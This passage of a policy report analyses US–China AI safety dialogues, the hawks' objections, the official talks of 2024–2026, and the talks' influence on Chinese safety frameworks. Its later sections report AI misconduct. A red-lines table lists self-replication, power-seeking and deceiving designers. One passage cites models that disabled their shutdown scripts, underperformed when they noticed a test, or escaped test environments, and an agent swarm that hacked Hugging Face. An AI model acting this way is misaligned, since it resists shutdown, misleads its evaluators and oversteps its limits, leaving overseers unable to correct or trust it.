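A harder problem for the scientists is the language of control that all three documents share. Lee responded to Xi Jinping's calls for human control by asking "whose control?", and thinks the Party's immediate concern is its own command over information and social order. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Chinese officials may use such language to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

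Chinese leaders' language has moved somewhat towards the scientists' meaning. Xi's speech at the 2026 conference contained what Arcesati called his first known reference to the loss of control over AI specifically, though she doubted that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real shift, arguing that China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share their worries now that Chinese models are close to the best.

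The word "terrorism" is more troubling. The 2025 Chinese standards require a developer to test its model with at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. One of the bodies that drafted the standards also helped write a set of sample questions. According to China Media Project, these questions treat academic research or public artwork as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism".

Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested a few, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan's democratization, Zhipu's model answered that there was no such thing. Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist have both signed IDAIS statements.

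The London signatories mostly avoided this trap by describing the harm instead of the culprit. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is the same event in both political systems. But they also welcomed cooperation between developers, police and Interpol to identify "malicious actors", without defining the term. Chinese police have a broad view of who is malicious. China kept the exiled Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa under an Interpol notice for years, until Interpol withdrew it in 2018. A hawk on the drafting committee would probably have asked for a clause limiting the cooperation to the kinds of attack described, which would have removed the difficulty.

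### Delaying open-weight models

The claim that these statements serve Beijing is weakest on open-weight models, which Beijing has promoted. In the 2023 Initiative the ministry asked countries to make AI available "under open-source terms", and the chair called open source a vital pathway. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning its models and the products built around them. Some of that dependency already exists in America. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to a Reuters report that Maxwell cites.

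Yao and Zhang signed the London proposal to delay dangerous releases even though it would slow China's most successful AI export, open-weight models. The official Chinese translation on the website of Zhang's institute keeps the passage on these models intact, so the Chinese side did not drop it at home.

Hawks have two decent answers. One is that Yao and Zhang gave up nothing by signing, since neither runs an open-weight company and Alibaba can ignore them. That is true, and it weakens the statement as a promise. But the hawks' complaint was that the text helps Beijing, and a demand doesn't help Beijing if Chinese companies ignore it.

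The other answer is that Beijing may be heading the same way for its own reasons. By July 2026, the press was reporting that China might restrict access to its open models. Arcesati couldn't tell whether the motive was safety or a fear of leaking know-how. Schaefer pointed out that the cost of training pushes companies towards closed models anyway, and expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers can publish. If that happens, the scientists and the state will want similar things, which they didn't when the scientists signed in April. Xi was still reaffirming China's commitment to open source three months later.

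The London proposal should appeal to Americans who want fewer Chinese models in American products, but no hawk seems to have said so. This is some evidence that the critics object more to the people the signatories associate with than to what they sign.

### Who learns more

Senator Dave McCormick came closest to arguing that China gains more than it gives when he complained about espionage. But he was talking about Sanders's approach as a whole, and no hawk has publicly weighed what China gained from a scientists' meeting against what it gave.

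The free-market think tank R Street has made a related argument about agreements between governments. Its *AI Dialogue with China* recalls the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the tonnage of battleships. The signatories designed their fleets around the caps for about a decade. Then Japan left in 1934 and built as it liked, while the others had navies organized around limits that their rival no longer recognized. It argues that an AI treaty would be harder to verify than a count of ships, so the side that complied would again be at a disadvantage.

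This is a reason to be wary of the "legal compact" on testing that the London signatories wanted, if only one country's developers would obey it. It doesn't justify keeping scientists from meeting, because IDAIS statements don't bind companies. R Street welcomes continuous talks and, like Singer, regrets that Beijing sent diplomats to the earlier official ones.

Former officials make the case for learning through dialogue more bluntly than scientists do. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Bengio justified the Beijing meeting by saying that the leading countries have to understand the risks together. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". According to Chow, she said that Americans who stay away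 do not get the chance to understand China's weaknesses, "much less how to exploit it". This hawkish argument for dialogue applies only partly to scientists, because Chu meant talks with officials. A professor knows more than a diplomat about the models but less about what the Party will decide.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general in the Thailand group, told DefenseScoop that the point of Track II is to have "open and candid discussions" that governments might not be able to have officially. Edelman gave the example of hearing from Beijing that AI is moving faster than even the Chinese government can keep up with. This is hardly a secret, but a planner who had assumed that Beijing had AI under control would plan differently after hearing it.

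There is also reason to expect Americans to learn more per meeting than they give away, because less is public about safety testing in China. American developers publish long accounts of their testing, which Chinese researchers can read at home. In China, only five of the ten leading developers reported safety results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia's figures in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke 2026). American company staff could still give away unpublished knowledge, which Guest and Williams wanted organizers to keep off the agenda, but IDAIS has had very few signatories from American companies.

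Hawks could instead argue that Americans may learn the wrong thing. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, which Singer saw as showing "a surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that China cares about the same risks as Americans do. Colville replied that ten of the 17 had contributed to the standards that put political security first, and probably understood the pledge in those terms. Lee adds that China's frontier-risk researchers seem to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, and that a Chinese developer usually worries more about breaking content rules than about a future catastrophe.

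A visitor who spends three days with Yao and Xue may come away understanding what they think but overestimating what Beijing will do. This can happen even if everyone is honest, so it seems to be the part of the legitimation objection that conveners should take most seriously. They could reduce the risk by having someone like Colville or Lee brief the Western participants before they fly out.

### The Chinese version of the objection

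Some Chinese commentators have the opposite suspicion, that the talks serve the United States. Thorbecke reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned in 2026 that AI safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China's technological rise. In September, when American AI leaders called for a slowdown, Chinese state media described the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should not overstretch "the national security concept".

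Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has stated the worry most precisely, in an essay published during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarizes the essay. Cai argues that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defined alone, and that AI security should not become a justification for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. Cai was not speaking for the government, but these seem to be things Chinese researchers have lost or fear losing.

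The suspicion has some basis. Washington had already put the organizations of two IDAIS signatories on its Entity List, and in November 2026 the United States and nine allies signed a declaration in San Francisco on securing the AI supply chain against China. Someone in Beijing who sees chip controls, blacklists and safety talks all coming from Washington may reasonably wonder whether they are part of one policy.

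Other Chinese experts are less worried. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause trouble in several fields at once, including nuclear and biological ones. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a solution.

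American hawks and Chinese sceptics each claim that safety talk is meant to hold their own country back, and they can't both be right. Each side notices mainly what it would lose from a slowdown. Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to Lee, at about the time Chinese state media were calling the same proposals an American scheme.

The London text has some support for both of them. Delaying open-weight releases would mostly burden Chinese companies. Verifying users' identities and monitoring their activity would mostly burden companies that sell access to closed models, and the leading ones are American. Screening DNA orders would affect synthesis firms in any country.

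Cai would accept official cooperation on much of what the London signatories discussed, including cyberattacks, loss of control, protecting infrastructure and reporting incidents. The obvious disagreement would be over open-weight models. Cai would object to a threshold for testing and delay that Washington set alone, but the London signatories wanted governments and developers to set it jointly and apply it to closed models as well.

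## Official US–China talks, and the hawks who prefer them

Like Cai Cuihong, some American hawks would accept official cooperation on AI safety if the officials negotiate from strength and scientists don't lead. By December 2026 the two governments had held one round of AI talks under Joe Biden and several meetings under Donald Trump, which is a short record for judging that preference.

### One round in Geneva

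The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant to the president, and Seth Center of the State Department headed the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with Washington, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator took part in a supporting role.

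The two governments issued separate accounts of the talks and no joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" but complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as the controls on chips. The two sides started no joint project, though both said they wanted to keep talking. The Biden administration never held a second round, although Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that November that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

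On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Ryan Hass called the Geneva round "shambolic". He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left the two delegations with different ideas of the agenda. American writers still disagree about what that agenda was. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Singer says the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks. Hass runs an unofficial dialogue and may be inclined to judge the official one harshly, but this disagreement supports his account. Geopolitechs was more positive, and considered it a meaningful step that such bitter rivals had sat down calmly at all.

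### The agreement in Beijing

When Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in another round of talks and bargained with Beijing mainly over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organizations, none of them Chinese, so they could repair their systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials then had a practical reason to talk, since Americans could find flaws in Chinese software that Chinese engineers couldn't yet detect.

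Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about the protocol on non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to begin a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump sounded unsure, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

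### New York and Washington, September 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven men on the Party's top committee, to lead its side. Beijing instead sent Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations. Bessent met He at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed, and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

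China's commerce ministry called the same occasion the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI was one item, alongside tariffs, in the eighth round of trade consultations.

Trump received Xi at the White House four days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the talks are limited to AI smarter than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

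Neither government explained when it would use the AI channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what one side would tell the other. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue, told Lim and Kok that the governments would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. A channel helps only if someone on the other end has permission to answer. Lim and Kok recalled that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

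The Chinese government spoke warmly of the talks that week. Xi said the two countries had "even more reasons to cooperate" in AI than to compete, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Days later, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the official dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump was again less eager than Xi, and said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

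### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next meeting to advance the dialogue. He wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways during that interview. The broadest version is that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Another is that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The narrowest is that nobody should launch a "major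 military operation" without a human being involved.

These would be very different agreements. Warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles on their own, because a sailor would react too slowly. The broadest version might require a person to approve every burst, while under the narrowest the gun could fire freely, since no one would call shooting down a missile a major operation. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent years compiling definitions because of this sort of ambiguity.

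The Chinese account doesn't make clear which version Xi accepted. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but the account mentions no agreement on military decisions. It also uses the ordinary term "artificial intelligence", two months after the White House announced that both countries had adopted Trump's term. The difference in wording is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about agreements that only one side has announced.

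The table sets out who led each meeting and separates what both governments confirmed from what only one of them announced.

| Meeting | American and Chinese leads | Both governments confirmed | One side announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Chhabra and Center; foreign ministry | A wish to keep talking | Nothing further |
| Beijing, 14–15 May 2026 | Trump; Xi | Government talks on AI | A protocol on non-state actors (US) |
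| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent; He Lifeng | A first session on AI | A proposal for incident alerts (US) |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Trump; Xi | A channel for AI incidents | A shared term, "super intelligence" (US) |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump; Xi | Human control of AI, in general terms | Human involvement in military decisions (US) |

The White House had promised that the dialogue would meet again by November. It is unclear whether it did, or whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the chip and export disputes unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs seem likely to come first.

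### McGuire's bargain and R Street's warning

Bessent comes closest to doing what the hawks who prefer official talks recommend. He attacked Sanders's panel in April, personally met He Lifeng in September, and said after Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead. But his April complaint was about advice on American law, and there is no sign that he extends it to private meetings of scientists. He gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own unofficial dialogue.

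Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants Washington to tighten its controls on technology exports while also negotiating with Beijing on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". McGuire argues that tougher controls would not rule out such cooperation, and that the safety talks should not cover export controls.

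One difficulty is that Beijing would have to accept limits from a country that was tightening chip controls and refusing to discuss them in the same talks. It might still agree if Chinese leaders feared the same accidents and attacks as the Americans. But then the agreement would result from that shared fear, and the chip controls would only keep China behind during the talks.

R Street welcomed talks in May 2026 but advised the government not to sign anything. Besides the naval treaty, it cites the Soviet Union's secret breach of the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which it thinks did more harm because the countries that complied did not expect it. It thinks AI would make cheating even easier, because a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look just like one that broke it.

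R Street would accept several measures short of a treaty, including voluntary norms, crisis channels and a common understanding of military AI. It points to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which was useful in crises without limiting either side's weapons. The September incident channel fits this advice well, but an agreement on military decisions would fit less well if the two governments made it a written rule.

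McGuire wants the talks to produce limits on AI, while R Street sees such limits as the main danger of talking. R Street doesn't discuss unofficial meetings, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote nothing from McGuire about them, so neither McGuire nor R Street can fairly be counted as an opponent of scientists' dialogues.

The conservative Heritage Foundation took a view of summits in general similar to R Street's. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), Heritage expects future engagement to focus on managing tensions, testing commitments and limiting risks, with the underlying rivalry unchanged. The incident channel would be an easy way to test a commitment, because the first serious accident would show whether Beijing uses it.

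### What officials have that scientists lack

The most obvious argument for official talks is that only officials can commit a state. The scientists who signed the London statement can't make any company run a test. Governments could, but they used that power very little in 2026. They agreed to talk and to set up a channel, and the larger promises come from one man's television interviews. R Street's warning also supports unofficial talks. If the danger is that Americans will keep an agreement while China cheats, it is safer to send people who can't sign for the country.

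Leverage is a stronger argument for official talks, because Washington can tighten or loosen chip controls and a professor has nothing comparable to offer or threaten. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen gave some evidence that the controls don't prevent talks. The Commerce Department announced new restrictions three days beforehand, including on Chinese use of chips in data centres abroad. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had asked governments to avoid such moves just before a meeting. Xi met Trump anyway, and the Chinese account of the meeting still called for cooperation on AI. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the relationship, so Beijing's response may come later.

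It is less clear that Washington can use this leverage to get safety measures. McGuire wants export controls kept off the agenda, Singer rejects any trade of chips for safety promises, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree with both. A negotiator who follows their advice can use chips as a threat but can't offer them in exchange. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may buy with a licence, because China was building up its own supply. If Chinese companies don't want these chips, China won't concede much for permission to buy them, though access to better ones would still be very valuable.

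AI is also hard to separate from trade in practice. He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in a trade round, and both are responsible for economic disputes that Beijing would like to settle. Talks like these are where someone is most likely to propose exchanging concessions on one for concessions on the other. Hawks who fear such a bargain have reason to want a different host for AI talks, even if they like having officials do the talking.

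Official talks also have an advantage in secrecy, because officials can use intelligence reports to discuss a cyberattack and face prosecution if they leak the reports. But much of what officials need to know is held by companies. Lim and Kok mention that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's engineers were best placed to find out what the agents were doing. Officials can pass on such news only after a company has told its government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the arrangement.

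Governments seem better placed than IDAIS signatories to verify an agreement, because they have satellites and spies, while a signatory can't inspect anybody's data centre. But if R Street is right that compliance and cheating look alike, officials can't verify much either. Scientists would have to invent the methods that might help, such as audits and monitoring of computing power, and SAIF already supervises research on them.

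MacCarthy and Schonander try to avoid the verification problem by borrowing the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would test and repair its own models for its own protection, and tell the other how. Neither would make its work conditional on the other's, so neither would lose by cooperating if the other cheated. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with hacking, weapons of mass destruction and serious errors in critical systems. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would go further and have the governments define red lines, which MacCarthy and Schonander think is too much to expect until some trust returns.

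They also advise American officials not to press China on open-weight models, because Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry and because Trump's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models. The London scientists, including two well-known Chinese scientists, had already asked for dangerous open models to be delayed. Unofficial participants could raise the subject because nobody would mistake their proposal for an American trade demand.

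### Diplomats and engineers

R Street, the think tank that most distrusts signed agreements, wants more technical people in official talks, which conflicts with the view that scientists should stay in the background. It complains that Beijing sent foreign ministry officials to Geneva instead of engineers and scientists, which "greatly limited the substance of the dialogue". Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all describe the same mismatch. R Street also criticizes Trump for putting the Treasury in charge, because the department knows about tariffs and currencies and has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

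A hawk can answer that the engineers should work for the government. MacCarthy and Schonander want roughly this, with senior officials providing authority and specialists from government agencies joining them. Singer would also include the AI companies, because they know most about their own models, and would have officials watch for self-interest on the companies' part. He thinks the companies could also help officials avoid accidentally revealing trade or military secrets. These are reasonable ways to keep the state in charge, and they don't require ending unofficial meetings.

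If Hass is right about why the Geneva round failed, engineers alone would not have saved it. He blamed the preparation and said both governments need to agree on an agenda beforehand. Unofficial experts could help by finding out early what the other side wants to discuss, but they can't make their governments act on the disagreements they find. Brookings and Tsinghua each published advice for official talks weeks before Geneva, with different priorities, and the delegations still arrived expecting different conversations.

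### Edelman's reply

R. David Edelman, Hass's colleague in the Brookings dialogue, said on the podcast that an unofficial (Track II) dialogue can't claim more access than official (Track I) talks, and that he hoped it would contribute better ideas. In his view, the governments' "total deniability" makes it safe to explore those ideas.

Edelman compared this with the United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity in which he had served. Its members tried to work out where policy was heading and reach common understandings, which governments could then adopt in part or reject. The comparison is useful, though governments chose those experts, while the US government does not choose who attends a Brookings meeting.

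Unofficial talks appeal to officials because an idea can fail there with little political damage. If an American delegate suggests that both countries report any AI system that escapes its operators, and the Chinese side reacts badly, the administration has no proposal to withdraw and Congress has none to attack. If the Chinese side is interested, an official can propose a better version later.

Washington can disown an American scholar's ideas more easily than Beijing can disown a Chinese scholar's. Brookings scholars are known to disagree with the American government, but when a Tsinghua scholar floats an idea, Americans tend to assume that someone in Beijing approved it. Hawks could count this as an advantage, since the idea may tell Americans something about official thinking. But the assumption could also mislead them if the scholar was speaking only for herself.

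Official talks are a good place to handle the incident channel and any promise about weapons. But officials are busy and need someone to think through the details, and most hawks who favour official talks could agree with Edelman about that.

### Congress in late 2026

On 18 September 2026, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for a sustained dialogue with China on AI. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. The signatories wanted shared red lines, a standing crisis channel, and action to stop powerful AI from spreading to third parties, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). They also asked the administration to facilitate talks between American and Chinese AI researchers.

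That last request implies that officials should encourage unofficial contact. It is unclear from the letter whether the lawmakers meant existing dialogues or wanted the government to arrange new ones. Bessent announced his proposal for incident alerts two days later, too soon for the letter to have prompted it.

On 5 November, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who works on technology, used hawkish language to argue for talks with China. "The Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems", he said, any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). His argument relies on the Party's self-interest rather than on trust in Beijing.

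Republican opinion of the talks is harder to determine. No Republican signed the September letter, but Democrats organized it, and the announcement doesn't mention whether they invited any Republicans. The Republicans who attacked Sanders's panel in April were objecting to him and his guests. In July MacCarthy and Schonander described members of Congress who wanted tough new limits on chip sales and on Chinese use of American technology in other countries' data centres. They thought such hawks could still support talks between governments. Some surely do, since a Republican president is holding the talks, but his involvement may also keep others from objecting publicly.

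The midterm elections on 3 November produced what the Carnegie Endowment's website calls a "New Democratic Congress". Congress can hold hearings on the dialogue and set its funding, but the president still decides whether officials meet. Meeks would ordinarily become chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee in January, so the request for researchers' talks would have a more powerful sponsor than it had in September.

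## Whether the dialogues changed what governments did

The 29 House Democrats who asked the administration to encourage talks between researchers assumed that governments benefit from them. Conveners assume the same when they raise money. Evidence for this is scarce, partly because officials who borrow ideas from private Track II meetings have no reason to say so, and deniability is part of these meetings' appeal.

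Four kinds of evidence would still make influence believable:

- The idea appears in unofficial papers before it appears in official ones.
- The official text uses the same wording, or at least draws the same distinctions.
- An official or a participant confirms how the idea reached the government.
- No simpler explanation accounts for what the government did.

When a government policy matches an expert proposal, explanations simpler than influence deserve the most attention. Unofficial experts have made many proposals since 2019, and governments have taken many actions on AI in that time, so some will match by chance or because everyone was reacting to the same news.

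### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue link this statement to their own work more readily than they do any other official act.

The dates and wording are consistent with the dialogue having influenced the leaders' statement. Brookings reported in April 2024 that the two teams had "built a common understanding" that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. The leaders made the same point seven months later. Both texts cover only that decision and don't rule out AI elsewhere in a nuclear force, such as in early-warning systems.

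The testimony is weaker evidence. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Colin Kahl said the participants were "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed the principle, which is not a claim that the dialogue caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, did make that claim, and said the progress came from publishing a common glossary. But the teams published their glossaries in August 2024, four months after Brookings reported the agreement on nuclear decisions.

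The Chinese participants have claimed less. When asked at the webinar how the dialogue had performed, Xiao Qian mentioned identifying risks, discussing rules for military AI and building the glossary, but not the Lima statement. In the essays that Xiao and colleagues published in June 2026, Sun Chenghao described the statement as a follow-up to the official talks in Geneva. Both had reason to credit the dialogue for the statement if they thought it had helped.

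A simpler explanation for the American half of the agreement is that human control was already American policy. In March 2021, the AI commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended that Washington seek this commitment from Beijing. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and the Pentagon repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. Kahl was then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, so he more likely brought the principle from the government to the dialogue than the reverse. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise.

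Therefore, only China's public position changed in Lima, and any influence from the dialogues must have come through the Chinese team. There is little sign that it did. Tsinghua's account of the first nine rounds, published in April 2024, left out nuclear weapons. Kimmel mentions that the two governments had their own working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so officials didn't need scholars to carry messages. Beijing also gave up very little, since it has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first and keeps launch authority with the top leadership.

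The dialogue may have helped in a smaller way. The teams had discussed AI and nuclear use in their first batch of hypothetical cases, so each government could have learned from its own experts that the other side would probably not object to the principle. That would help an official decide whether to put the subject before the two presidents. Neither government has confirmed that this happened.

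An article in Tech Policy Press says that the Brookings and Tsinghua talks also "helped lay the groundwork" for the Geneva meeting itself. The talks did come first, and Brookings wrote that the teams had worked discreetly partly so that the governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other. The confusion over the agenda in Geneva suggests that the talks provided only limited preparation.

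### Red lines and the Chinese frameworks

The IDAIS scientists reached the Chinese government more directly, presenting their red lines to senior officials in Beijing in March 2024. Six months later TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework. It has published a new version every September since.

The frameworks are nonbinding guidance, but Chinese regulators quickly turn such guidance into technical standards. If IDAIS influenced Chinese policy, the evidence is most likely to be in these frameworks. The table compares each red line with the closest passage in them.

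| IDAIS red line, March 2024 | Closest passage in a Chinese framework |
|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval | 2024: AI might one day copy itself. 2026: its self-improvement might outrun human prediction and control |
| Seeking power | 2024: AI might seek outside power. 2026: models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | 2025: terrorists might obtain the knowledge, so developers should keep sensitive data out of training |
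| Carrying out cyberattacks autonomously | 2026: an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may decide to attack a system and do so |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | 2026: models may deceive testers and hide what they can do |

By September 2026, every red line had an official counterpart. The earliest is also the closest in wording. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists among future dangers an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* highlighted these frontier risks when the framework appeared. An IDAIS participant could fairly cite the framework's passage as possible evidence of the dialogues' influence.

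But the drafters could have found this wording elsewhere. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a document that used nearly the same language to describe outside tests of whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources. Chinese policy scholars read that document, and Xiao cited it in a March 2026 Tsinghua report.

The broader worry about losing control of AI appeared in official Chinese texts before IDAIS began. In September 2021, the expert committee that Xue Lan chairs issued ethical norms saying that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control. On 18 July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical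 moments". Both quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the drafters of the 2025 framework also recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and put human control first in a new list of principles for trustworthy AI. The framework's acknowledgments name government-linked technical bodies, laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei, so its ideas could have come from many sources. Sheehan and Singer think the drafters wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. TC260 released the framework during China's Cybersecurity Week, and Beijing took a different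 initiative to the United Nations the following week. A Chinese expert told China Daily (2025) that China was "further aligning with international norms" in this version, which is evidence of foreign influence in general but not of influence by IDAIS.

The wording of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) suggests that its drafters instead followed the leadership and its own advisers. The principle on preventing loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response and, at the end, for AI always to remain under human control. Xi had listed the same measures in almost the same order in his speech to the World AI Conference two months earlier. The preface raises the possibility that AI's self-improvement will exceed human prediction and control. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, used nearly the same phrase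 in Shanghai that July.

The drafters also responded to events. In a box on unexpected behaviour, they cite industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, played down their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and intruded into real systems. The last sounds like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, gave a similar explanation for the new version in an interview reproduced by the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said the drafters turned to the risks from agents because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

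The scientists and TC260 also treated the same dangers differently. The IDAIS signatories wrote that no AI system should be able to consistently deceive its designers, which would rule out building such a system. TC260 classed deception as a model defect, alongside made-up answers, and listed countermeasures developers should use to manage it. The phrase "red line" also seems to have changed meaning. Wen's interviewer used it for things the new framework forbids people to do when they download and use open-source models. TC260 also counted other countries' export controls among the risks to AI security, which no IDAIS statement has done.

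No Chinese official has credited the scientists. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the frameworks carry out the government's own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and names two institutes close to the internet regulator among the drafters of the latest one. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that academic debates on AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking" in China.

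IDAIS probably helped the case for AI safety inside China, because officials heard foreign Turing Award winners agree with warnings they already knew from Chinese scientists. That might have made it easier for a drafter to keep a strange-sounding sentence about AI seizing control. But Xue and other Chinese participants already advise the government, so they could have influenced the frameworks without attending the dialogue at Ditchley Park.

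### The incident channel

Scott Bessent announced a protocol on non-state actors in May 2026, and both governments confirmed an incident channel in September. Experts acting unofficially had already asked for something like each of these.

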